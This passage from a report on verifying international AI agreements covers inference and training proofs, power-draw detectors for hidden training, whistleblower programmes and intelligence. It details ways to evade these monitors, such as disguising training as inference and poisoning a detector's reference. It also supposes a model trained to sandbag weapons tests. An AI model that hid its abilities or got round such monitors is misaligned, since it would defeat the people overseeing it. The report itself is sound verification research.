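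Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to the theft of a model's weights. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its servers, because the weights are far larger than the text it normally sends out. A thief who controlled the servers could still hide the weights in ordinary answers, as a Prover could at the gateway. Rinberg and colleagues rerun answers and look for words that rounding differences cannot explain, which makes this much slower but does not rule it out. The same check would reduce the gateway's largest leak.

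Another approach compares the numbers inside the model. An ordinary hash doesn't work for this, because a difference in the last digit of one number changes the hash completely. *TOPLOC* (2025) uses a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the numbers do. In its tests, it caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. These results are good evidence that it can detect a company substituting a cheaper model, but weaker evidence that it can detect changes by a state that has studied the method and keeps them within the fingerprint's tolerance.

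Jin and colleagues tested whether such a cheat could pass as rounding error by searching for small changes to a model's internal numbers that would alter its output. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, many of these changes were about the size of ordinary rounding differences, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. In float32, which uses 32 bits, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and even the smallest successful attack stood out. They therefore recommend at least float32 for checking inference. They think a provider would rarely have time to find such a change while a customer waits for an answer, but they do not count this as a guarantee.

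Requiring float32 could increase memory use and computing time, which companies reduce by using shorter formats. Both versions of Maverick in the FlashProve comparison used 8 bits or fewer. A Prover would have to accept slower service, or both sides would have to make the shorter formats give exactly the same result every time.

### Rerunning small pieces of training

The same paper presents AFTUNE, a system for checking fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Jin and colleagues designed it for a customer who sends data to a cloud company, never sees the weights, and wants to know whether the company trained the model as promised. In treaty terms, the cloud company is the Prover and the customer is the Verifier.

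Each training step passes data through a model's layers and adjusts the weights. AFTUNE divides this work into a grid of blocks, each covering a group of layers over a group of steps, such as four layers over eight steps. The Prover saves the numbers at the edges of each block and sends hashes of them to the Verifier while training continues at nearly full speed on ordinary chips.

After training, the Verifier picks some blocks at random. A protected part of an ordinary processor on the Prover's premises loads the saved numbers for each block and checks them against the hashes. It then repeats the block's computation and compares the results, allowing for rounding. The Prover computes the hashes itself, but it can't simply invent the numbers, because each block's computation has to lead from the numbers at one edge to those at the other, and neighbouring blocks share an edge.

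Jin and colleagues measured the cost of training on 2,048 examples with two language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Block size | Extra training time | Saved data | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers × 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |
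| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers × 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 seconds |

Using larger blocks leaves fewer edges to save and hash, but each block takes longer to check and accumulates more rounding error. Storage could become a problem in longer training runs. The runs in the table took only one to two and a half minutes. If storage grew in proportion to the number of examples, training Qwen3-14B on a million examples would require about 87 terabytes, even with the largest blocks.

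The chance of catching a cheat depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. With Llama-3.1-8B, checking 5% of blocks would have about an 87% chance of catching a company that skipped a quarter of the training steps. If the company instead altered 10% of the weights at a single step, checking half of all blocks would have only a 50% chance of catching it. Targeting the blocks most likely to be affected improves the odds. If someone had replaced 10% of the training data, a random check of 20% of all blocks would have a 36% chance of detecting it, but checking 10% of the blocks where data enter the model would have a 98% chance. The Prover must not know the Verifier's plan in advance, so Jin and colleagues prefer to start checking after training ends.

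In the weapons example, AFTUNE could help show that the developer produced the weights it now serves by applying the declared fine-tuning to the tested weights, without extra training that removed the model's refusals. It would not detect a second copy that the developer had trained secretly. The data would also be a problem, because AFTUNE's customers supply their own data and know what is in it, while a foreign inspector would have to test data that the developer wants to keep secret.

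AFTUNE also relies completely on the protected hardware, and Jin and colleagues leave attacks on that hardware outside the scope of their work. That may be reasonable for a customer and a cloud company, but such attacks are one of the main problems between rival states. The two sides could instead repeat the computation for each block in a verification cluster. Since each block contains only part of the model, the cluster would not need enough memory to hold the whole model.

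A zero-knowledge proof of training would not require trusted hardware, but training involves more computation than inference because it must also work out how to change every weight after running the model on each batch of data. Jin and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, a 2025 system that proves only a light form of fine-tuning in which most weights stay fixed, because proving more would take too much computation. If proving full training took 72 times as much computation as the training itself, as FlashProve's proofs do for inference, proving a run on 10,000 chips in the same time as the run would require 720,000 chips. For now, repeating samples of the computation is the more realistic way to check large training runs.

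### Testing a secret model with secret questions

A Verifier may need to test a model without seeing its weights, and without letting the developer see the test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) solved the first part of this problem by combining zero-knowledge proofs of a model's outputs on a set of questions into a certificate that a model with fixed, secret weights had reached a certain score. Without such a certificate, outsiders have to trust the results a developer reports.

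FlashProve's speed makes this more practical. A test of 500 questions, each within the 1,024-token limit, would take about 77 minutes on one H100 and produce about 9 gigabytes of proofs. But the developer would see the questions, because it needs them to run the model and make the proofs.

If the developer commits to its weights before the Verifier sends the questions, it can no longer train that model to pass. But it could still train its next model on them, so the Verifier would need new questions each time. If the questions contain dangerous knowledge about weapons, sending them even once may be too risky.

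Keeping both the questions and the weights secret requires confidential computing or a verification cluster. Anthropic has worked with the security company Pattern Labs on *confidential inference*, in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read users' encrypted data. Anthropic also sees this as a way to protect its weights. In a secret test, the developer's weights and the Verifier's questions would be encrypted, and the server would release only the score, much as in OpenMined's demonstration.

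This can be done with existing hardware, but noze points out that Nvidia's promises for the H100 do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. A state that kept the server in its own building might therefore read the questions or forge the score. A verification cluster would reduce this danger, but secrecy would then depend on guards as well as chips.

The table compares the main methods by what they cost, whom they require each side to trust and what they reveal.

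| Method | Computing cost | What the two sides must trust | What the Verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof with FlashProve | About 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU time for each proved answer | The mathematics and the software; no special hardware | The question and answer, a fingerprint of the weights and normally the architecture |
| Rerunning answers in a verification cluster | At most about one extra run for each sampled answer, plus the cluster | The guards and each side's own computer | Only the verdict, if the cluster is secure |
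| Rerunning training blocks with AFTUNE | 11% to 36% more training time in the language-model tests, plus storage and checks | The protected hardware | Hashes and the results of the checks |
| Secret test in protected hardware | One run of the test, plus the cost of protection | The hardware's maker, and whoever guards it | Only the score, if the hardware is secure |

### The right model can still be unsafe

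A valid FlashProve proof would show that the approved model's weights produced certain words, whether those words were instructions for a weapon or a refusal to write them. Someone still has to test the model to determine whether its outputs are dangerous.

The test may also be misleading, because a developer could train its model to answer badly whenever a question looks like a weapons test. The proof of the low score would still be valid, since the committed model did give those answers. A certificate for a fixed list of questions cannot reveal hidden abilities, so the Verifier would need testers who can look for them, for example by training a copy of the model to try harder.

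Companies also rely on safeguards outside the model, such as the separate filters around GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer could pass a test with those filters on, then serve the same weights to some customers with the filters off, and still pass every check of the weights. To prevent this, the rule would have to require the developer to commit to each filter as well as to the model, and to show that every answer passed through the filters before it reached the user.

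## Tests of power measurements that reveal hidden training

Proofs and reruns do not detect training that a Prover never declares, but this training still uses electricity, which a Verifier can measure from outside the chips. Several studies in 2026 tested how well such measurements detect training that someone is trying to hide.

### Why training has a rhythm

A language model processes a user's prompt all at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy and draws a lot of power. It then generates the answer one token at a time. Memory speed limits this stage, so the chip draws less power. Because a busy server handles many requests at different stages, its power use is irregular.

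Training repeats a fixed cycle. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions from a batch of data. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation, the chip works out how each weight should change. The optimiser update then changes the weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that this update is the easiest part of training to recognise, because it causes a short dip in current that does not occur during inference.

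When many chips train one model together, they have to stop computing to combine their results. These pauses make the whole cluster's power draw rise and fall about once a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

### What a clamp gives away

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a flexible coil around the cables that power an Nvidia H200. The coil senses the current's magnetic field and has no access to the chip's data. Each reading is a single number for the combined activity of billions of transistors, so the effects of individual weights and words are mixed together. Almost all of the signal's power was below 20,000 cycles a second, while the chip runs at more than a billion. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect a model to look much the same from outside whether it is answering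 questions about sports or cybersecurity.

The current may still reveal some secrets. *Energon* (2025) used a GPU's power and temperature readings to identify a model's family with over 89% accuracy, along with details of its architecture. Measurements closer to the chip can reveal more. *Kraken* (2026) describes extracting a model's weights from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes recovering prompts and answers from small devices. These attacks use a much richer signal than a power cable carries, so they don't show that a clamp would leak weights, but they give the Prover a reason to inspect any sensor before accepting it. Even a crude power record would show how busy a company's service is and when a large training run begins.

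A slower sensor would leak less information. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their recordings from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%. The two sides could also keep the recordings in a verification cluster and release only the alarms.

### Detectors trained on forbidden work

The Verifier could record the signal during many examples of training and inference on its own chips, then train a *classifier*, a program that sorts new recordings into those categories. Scher and Thiergart see two weaknesses. The Prover's chips, software and models may differ from the Verifier's, and the Prover can change how its training looks in the recordings. In their example, training uses 40% of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20%. Slowing training to match inference would take twice as long or require twice as many chips, which a determined state might accept.

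Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of the power used by one H200 GPU. The recordings covered 17 models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each used for inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier correctly sorted 97% of recordings of models it had not been trained on. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, each of which cut training speed by 28% to 69% in the models they measured.

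To imitate a Prover using a new disguise, Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier on each of four disguises after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the hardest, which mixed small updates into long stretches of inference, it caught 48% to 88%. An update took up only about 1% of each recording, too little to change the averages that the classifier used. A second test, which looked for the update's brief dip in current, raised detection to at least 98%. But they designed that test with this disguise in mind, so the result is weaker evidence about untested disguises.

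In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used a classifier to detect training from nine readings that a GPU reports about itself once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The classifier was 98.2% accurate overall, but it mistook about 3% of other work for training.

They also played both evader and detector for five rounds, inventing ways to disguise training and then retraining the classifier. In the last round, the evader could study how the classifier worked. Detection fell to between 43% and 87% for disguises from that round that the classifier had not been trained on. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs. This is encouraging because large models need many GPUs, but the tests used at most eight.

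Because these readings come from the chip, a Prover who controls it could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume tamper-resistant hardware, which again raises the question of whose chips to trust. A clamp avoids that question, but someone has to install and guard it.

A classifier may also fail in a new setting. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The classifier trained on disguised examples caught three runs of training hidden alongside inference, but it also labelled all ordinary prompt reading as training. The one trained without disguised examples made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed the best-hidden run. The recording equipment and software differed between the studies, so this was not a like-for-like test. A Verifier that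 brought a classifier from its own laboratory to a foreign data centre would face at least as many differences.

### Detectors that know only the declared work

Scher and Thiergart proposed recording the Prover's permitted work instead. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, confirm what was running and record its power use or other outward signs. Later, without access to the code, they would check whether the chips still behaved the same way. Kimpson calls this a *signature check*. It is harder to evade than a classifier because hidden training has to look like the particular work the Prover declared, not just any kind of inference.

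Kimpson tested the idea on one H200 hosted by Amodo, the firm building the pilot system with network taps, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling, all with a small model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest only to recordings of this work. This program repeatedly splits the data at random, and an unusual recording is isolated after only a few splits. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways.

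Kimpson then ran the check continuously, starting a new window every second and raising an alarm whenever three of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar. The check caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes.

The detector raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. It raised none during those 28 minutes, when the chip was generating text, but that is still compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 alarms an hour. Kimpson also chose the disguises in advance and left out the one that had most weakened the classifiers. An operator who studied the detector and adapted to it might hide training better.

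An alarm from a signature check means only that the work was undeclared. Computation unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. An agreement relying on this method would therefore have to require the Prover to declare everything its chips do. Whenever a new kind of work changed the signature, inspectors would need to see the code again.

Scher and Thiergart suggest recording the signatures while the model handles harmless data, and having inspectors live on site with limited contact with home. They think the method could be ready in under two years. It reduces how often inspectors see secrets, but it makes each recording session more sensitive.

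### How a bad reference blinds the monitor

The reference in Kimpson's experiment has two parts. The program uses one set of recordings to establish what declared work looks like, and a second set to choose the score above which a window counts as suspicious. This threshold is the score that 95% of the windows in the second set fall below. The table shows the results of changing either part.

| Reference | Detection of training | Response to declared work |
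|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 hidden episodes caught | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Both parts contain only text generation | All training hidden alongside inference flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| First part contains only text generation; second also contains idling | All 188 hidden episodes missed | No alarms |
| 90 seconds of training added to the second part | Best-hidden run missed completely | No extra alarms |
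| Training makes up 7% of the first part | Ordinary full training of a model missed completely | No extra alarms |

If both parts contain only text generation, the Verifier can tell that something is wrong because alarms go off constantly during idle time. The other three failures give no warning, and they can happen by accident, such as when inspectors forget to include idling in the first part.

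They also give a dishonest Prover a way to hide training. The second set had 340 windows, or about 28 minutes of recordings. Adding 18 windows of training, which then made up 5% of the set, was enough to raise the threshold into the range of scores that training receives, so hidden training could pass as normal.

The Verifier can test for silent failure with a *positive control*, which means running work it knows is training and checking that the monitor flags it. This would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, while the working monitor flagged 100%.

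The same control would not have exposed the 90 seconds of added training. That monitor flagged more than 99.66% of ordinary training but missed the best-hidden run, which looked much more like the declared work. A control therefore has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training the Verifier hopes to catch would. The Verifier can build the signature check without examples of disguised training but needs them to test it, and passing that test is little evidence that the check would catch a better disguise.

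Kimpson compares the reference to the template in warhead inspections, where the hardest problem is showing that the template is genuine. Inspectors would have to witness the recordings and make sure no training was running on chips the Prover controls. They would also need several sessions, because in one check, a reference taken from about four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of text generation from other days.

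### From one chip to 100,000

Suppose every chip in a large data centre had one false alarm per 8.8 hours. With 100,000 chips, the Verifier would receive

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour

This rate is only an illustration because it is based on one alarm, and the same evidence is compatible with anything from about 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour. Busy chips may also behave differently from a mostly idle one. But even 300 alarms an hour would be far too many for inspectors to investigate in person.

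Pooling the alarms would help, because a large training run needs many chips at once. Suppose each false alarm lasts 10 seconds and the chips' alarms are independent. About 32 of the 100,000 chips would be giving false alarms at any moment, and the number would rarely exceed 50. If 1,000 chips secretly began training together, the number of alarms would jump to about 1,000. The Verifier could ignore anything below 100 simultaneous alarms and still catch this run, though it would miss a hidden job on 50 chips. The independence assumption is weak, since a software update could make thousands of chips doing legitimate work look unfamiliar at the same time.

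Before anyone visited, the Verifier could follow up on the remaining alarms by demanding the stored records for the chips and times in question and rerunning that work in the verification cluster. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation.

The Verifier could also put one meter on the whole data centre and look for the once-a-second rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested this in simulation, using only two meter readings a second. When the operator did nothing to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so an honest data centre would set off about three false alarms a day.

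To reduce these, they combined the evidence from successive windows. For each window, they estimated *p*, the share of honest windows that would look at least as suspicious, and gave the window a value of

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

A window with p = 0.01 gets a value of 5, and an unremarkable one with p = 0.64 gets 0.625. The test multiplies the values and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Five windows in a row with p = 0.01 are enough, since 5⁵ = 3,125. If honest windows are independent, an honest data centre has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 1,000.

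Only one of the eight disguises tested hid a large share of the windows. In its strongest form, it hid 73% of them, but the combined test still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a test with a model of just 30 million parameters, the disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by 93%.

No one has yet tried this method on a real data centre. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but had to build their own model of inference and did not check it against real recordings. Some legitimate work, such as processing large batches of prompts, might have a similar rhythm to training. Equipment that smooths a data centre's demand on the electricity grid could also hide the rhythm of training, in which case the Verifier would need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

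Total energy use reveals less than the pattern of power draw over time. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the same researchers hid extra work equal to 41% of an A100 chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run. Compute accounting would therefore require rerunning workloads as well as metering energy.

All these detectors also depend on how companies train models today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart. Scher and Thiergart describe a future in which most of the cost of training comes from having models generate training data. Generating data is inference, so a classifier would label it correctly, and a signature check might match it to declared work. The Verifier would then need to find out what the Prover did with the data, which a power meter cannot show.

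## Evidence from whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The people who work with that data would know what it is for. Baker and colleagues propose three human layers (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence), which depend on how hard it is to keep all those people quiet.

These methods need no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) compares 28 ways of checking limits on AI research and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence would probably be best at finding covert projects. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready within a year. It is much less clear how often they would work.

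### Who would know

Different violations need different accomplices. The table condenses a list by Baker and colleagues.

| Violation | People likely to know |
|---|---|
| A false declaration, or a declared model that breaks the rule (1A, 1B) | Researchers and engineers on the project, officials who ordered the violation, specialists who fooled the monitoring equipment |
| Undeclared work in a known data centre (2A) | Much the same people, plus the staff who manage the cluster |
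| A hidden data centre (2B) | Researchers, officials and specialists, plus builders, guards, maintenance workers, suppliers of chips and power, and finance and legal staff |

OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others, such as the people who built the data centres. A Prover who wanted to defeat a chip's security might also need people with rare skills. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A Verifier might therefore be able to give most of the leading researchers a chance to report.

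### How a source could speak safely

Suppose an engineer knows that a developer is serving the public a second, untested model. Reporting this by encrypted message may not be safe, because a hostile state could film the engineer's keyboard or control the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that staff speak to the Verifier in person, in a building near their offices that the Verifier has secured. If only whistleblowers went there, the visit would expose them, so the agreement would require the Prover to send its relevant employees regularly, for visits of equal length.

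The Prover might hold back the people who know too much, or send impostors. To detect this, the Verifier could compare the visitors' names with those on published papers, test whether they know what someone in their job should know, and check whether the team is about the normal size. Any visitor could also reveal that someone was missing. A company with 100,000 employees could not send everyone, so it would send mainly the most relevant staff.

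Many employees would know only a fragment of the relevant facts. An engineer might remember that a training job used 8,000 chips without knowing that the company had declared 5,000. Baker and colleagues suggest loading the declarations onto a computer in a supervised room, where each employee reads the parts about their own work. A representative of each side watches the employee, but neither can see the screen or keyboard. The Verifier takes away only a hash of the files, which it uses to confirm that they match what the Prover declared elsewhere.

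The two sides would agree beforehand on what the Verifier may ask. For the weapons rule, the permitted questions might include whether the company has served any model that it did not submit for testing, and whether anyone has asked the employee to alter a record. An employee could describe a violation in general terms and say where to look, but could not hand over weights, data or code. Afterwards, the Prover could ask its staff what the Verifier had asked, to check whether inspectors were seeking trade secrets. However, the Prover could use the same conversation to press employees about their answers.

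Whistleblowers' reports would go to a confidential body, not to the press. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty in which a central technical body runs secure channels for reports, which can be anonymous. Revealing a source's identity without authorisation would violate the treaty. The paper cites the IAEA, whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks.

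However, the draft also requires the technical body to give the United States and China all the compliance-relevant information it receives, without filtering. Read literally, that includes a Chinese engineer's report about a Chinese project, and the details could identify the engineer even if the body removed the name. The draft lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but few people would accuse their government while one of its officials was listening. Scher and Thiergart would hold interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of safety.

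### Rewards and asylum

The usual model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three people who revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the three received $83 million.

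Large rewards also tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when the Verifier can confirm an allegation independently. Someone would also have to fund the rewards, because a government that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine that could cover them. Scher and colleagues left rewards out of their draft and warn that other countries may see rewards as paying citizens to betray their own state.

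Scher and Thiergart propose guaranteed asylum for sources. The draft treaty extends it to their families, whom a government might otherwise punish, and promises travel documents and safe transit. American law has precedents for this. A 1949 law lets the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union, including weapons experts. But a source who flees is no longer anonymous, and the Prover can start destroying evidence as soon as it notices the source is gone.

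### How many people can keep a secret?

Suppose *n* people know of a violation, and each reports it with probability *q*, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one report reaches the Verifier is

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1%, the chance is about 95% with 300 people and 18% with 20.

The 1% is only an assumption, and past scandals suggest a lower figure. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used a similar model to estimate how likely each insider was to expose a secret in a given year. The estimate was about 4 in a million for both the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. It was 250 in a million for faulty forensic work at the FBI. At the FBI rate, 300 people would have about a 7% chance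 of exposing a violation within a year, compared with about 0.1% at the PRISM rate.

Grimes made these estimates deliberately low, for instance by assuming that all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency knew about PRISM. If only 1,000 knew, the rate would be about 30 times higher. But the estimates come only from secrets that got out. None of the three organisations regularly sent its staff to a protected room where an outsider asked them about violations, so a formal programme might do much better, though nobody has measured by how much.

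The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but fear and loyalty affect whole groups. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the Prover has frightened everyone into silence, and otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1%, but the chance of detection with 300 people falls from 95% to 50%. Adding more people would hardly raise it, because there would still be a 50% chance that everyone stays silent.

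A Prover can also divide the work into compartments. If 300 people work on a project but only 20 understand that it breaks the rule, the relevant n is 20. Letting employees compare the fragments they know with the Prover's declarations is meant to counter this. Baker and colleagues doubt that it would work against a Prover determined to combine compartments with loyal staff.

AI agents could shrink n further. If they replaced nine-tenths of a team of 300, the remaining 30 people would have a 26% chance of exposing a violation if each still had a 1% chance of reporting it. To restore the overall chance to 95%, each would have to be almost ten times as likely to report. Some people would probably remain, such as managers, builders and maintenance workers. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI agents that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to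 report them. The Prover could remove this training, but whoever removed it would become another potential witness.

### What insiders have exposed

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then expanded its weapons programme under the cover of Biopreparat, a network of civilian institutes. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The scale of the programme became clear only after October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. Tens of thousands of people had worked in the programme by then. Many knew only a cover story, and those who knew more had few safe ways to tell anyone.

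The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Most of them did not know what they were building, and the public found out only in August 1945. The Soviet government knew years earlier because a few scientists with access to the designs, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, were spying for it. Those few were more valuable as sources than 100,000 other workers because they knew what the project was and already had a secret channel for reporting on it.

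In 1986, the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear weapons plant. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. His case shows why a source would want more than a promise of confidentiality, even though Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and he therefore exposed no violation of it.

Hussein Kamel's defection from Iraq shows both how insiders can help verification and how their evidence can be misused. Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run the weapons programmes before he defected to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then admitted to much more work on biological weapons and handed over a large store of documents. Kamel also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. This was largely true, but before the 2003 invasion American officials cited his defection as evidence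 of Iraqi deception and left out his statement that the weapons had been destroyed. An insider's report of compliance is easy to dismiss because the Prover would want its insiders to report compliance anyway.

Another Iraqi, codenamed Curveball, told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for biological weapons. American analysts relied mainly on German reports of what he had said. The US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but investigators found no such laboratories after the invasion. In 2011, Curveball admitted that he had made the story up. He had been seeking asylum when he first told it, and the prospect of asylum, which protects honest sources, may have encouraged him to lie.

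An AI regime could guard against false reports by treating each one as a lead to check. Random checks of data-centre records would probably miss a single forbidden act, but an employee who knew when and on which cluster it happened could tell the Verifier which records to demand. Rerunning the recorded work in the verification cluster would then confirm or refute the report without anyone having to trust the employee.

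### Interviews and lie detection

Inspectors already have some rights to question staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets them interview people who work at a facility, and the IAEA can question operators under its wider inspection powers. In an AI company, a Verifier could ask several people separately who had approved a training job, when it ran and how many chips it used. To sustain a false story, they would all have to give consistent answers. A government could rehearse those answers with staff, but every rehearsal would involve more people in the deception.

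Scher also suggests regularly asking at least five employees from different divisions to sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. This requires few resources and forces violators to lie explicitly, but Scher thinks it would fail against a highly competent adversary.

A reliable lie detector would make interviews much more powerful, but the polygraph, which records signs of stress such as changes in breathing and sweating, is not reliable. The CIA requires it for all staff, yet CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. Scher, citing a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, notes that scientists have not established that the polygraph is reliable for screening.

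Screening is especially difficult because most people have nothing to hide. As a hypothetical example, suppose 5 of a company's 300 employees are concealing a violation, and a test flags 80% of liars and 10% of honest people. The test would flag about 34 employees, only 4 of them liars. At a company of the same size with no violation, it would flag about 30, so the Verifier could hardly tell the two companies apart.

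Scher would still use weak signals as a reason to investigate further, and proposes that states sponsor research into better lie detection. Baker and colleagues accept that better lie detection could strengthen interviews, but decline to recommend developing it because it could be abused. A government could use it to find dissidents. The Prover could also use it when asking its own employees whether they had reported anything, which would undermine the whistleblower programme.

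### Speaking out inside AI companies

So far, whistleblowing at AI companies has mostly concerned safety practices, not treaties. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

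They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. An international agreement could close part of this gap by making it against the rules to run an untested model. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cancel any contract that stopped someone from reporting a violation.

Proving retaliation is harder. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protection, do not establish which account is true, but they argue that other employees learn to stay quiet when almost nobody can prove retaliation.

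California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. This protection covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who noticed undeclared training might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

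The European Union's AI Act extends existing EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Under the original timetable, this took effect in August 2026. The protections would help a source only if the violation they reported also broke a European rule.

The United States had no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers in August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to widen the proposals before it. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A federal law that overrode California's protections without replacing them could leave some employees with less protection than they have now.

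China's Data Security Law lets anyone report violations of it to the Chinese authorities, who must keep the person's identity confidential. But Chinese criminal law punishes people who give state secrets to foreign organisations, so an engineer who told international inspectors about a secret state project could be charged. An American who revealed a classified project would run a similar risk under US law. A treaty between rivals would need a right to report one's own government to an outside body, which none of these domestic laws provides. IAEA safeguards do not provide it either, and Scher and colleagues note that nothing in them would protect an informant from a vengeful government.

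### Intelligence without consent

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence even if the Prover sends no one to be interviewed. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START accepted some of this intelligence gathering, since each side promised not to interfere with the satellites and other remote sensors that the other used for verification. To detect a covert AI project, agencies could also look for payments to rent chips, unusual hiring, or researchers who suddenly stop publishing. Scher suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as a covert project to catch people willing to join it or sell it chips.

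The agencies can start by tracing hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to a company that owns them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, which would leave about a million chips that could be in hidden data centres. Research on better algorithms is harder to find because it needs so little equipment. According to Scher, about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A search for large buildings would miss such a small project, which would also have few potential whistleblowers.

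States' intelligence agencies differ widely in what they can do. Baker and colleagues suggest that in a treaty that included the United States and China, a country with weak intelligence services could rely on each of the two to watch the other. That works only if the state doing the watching has found the violation and wants to expose it.

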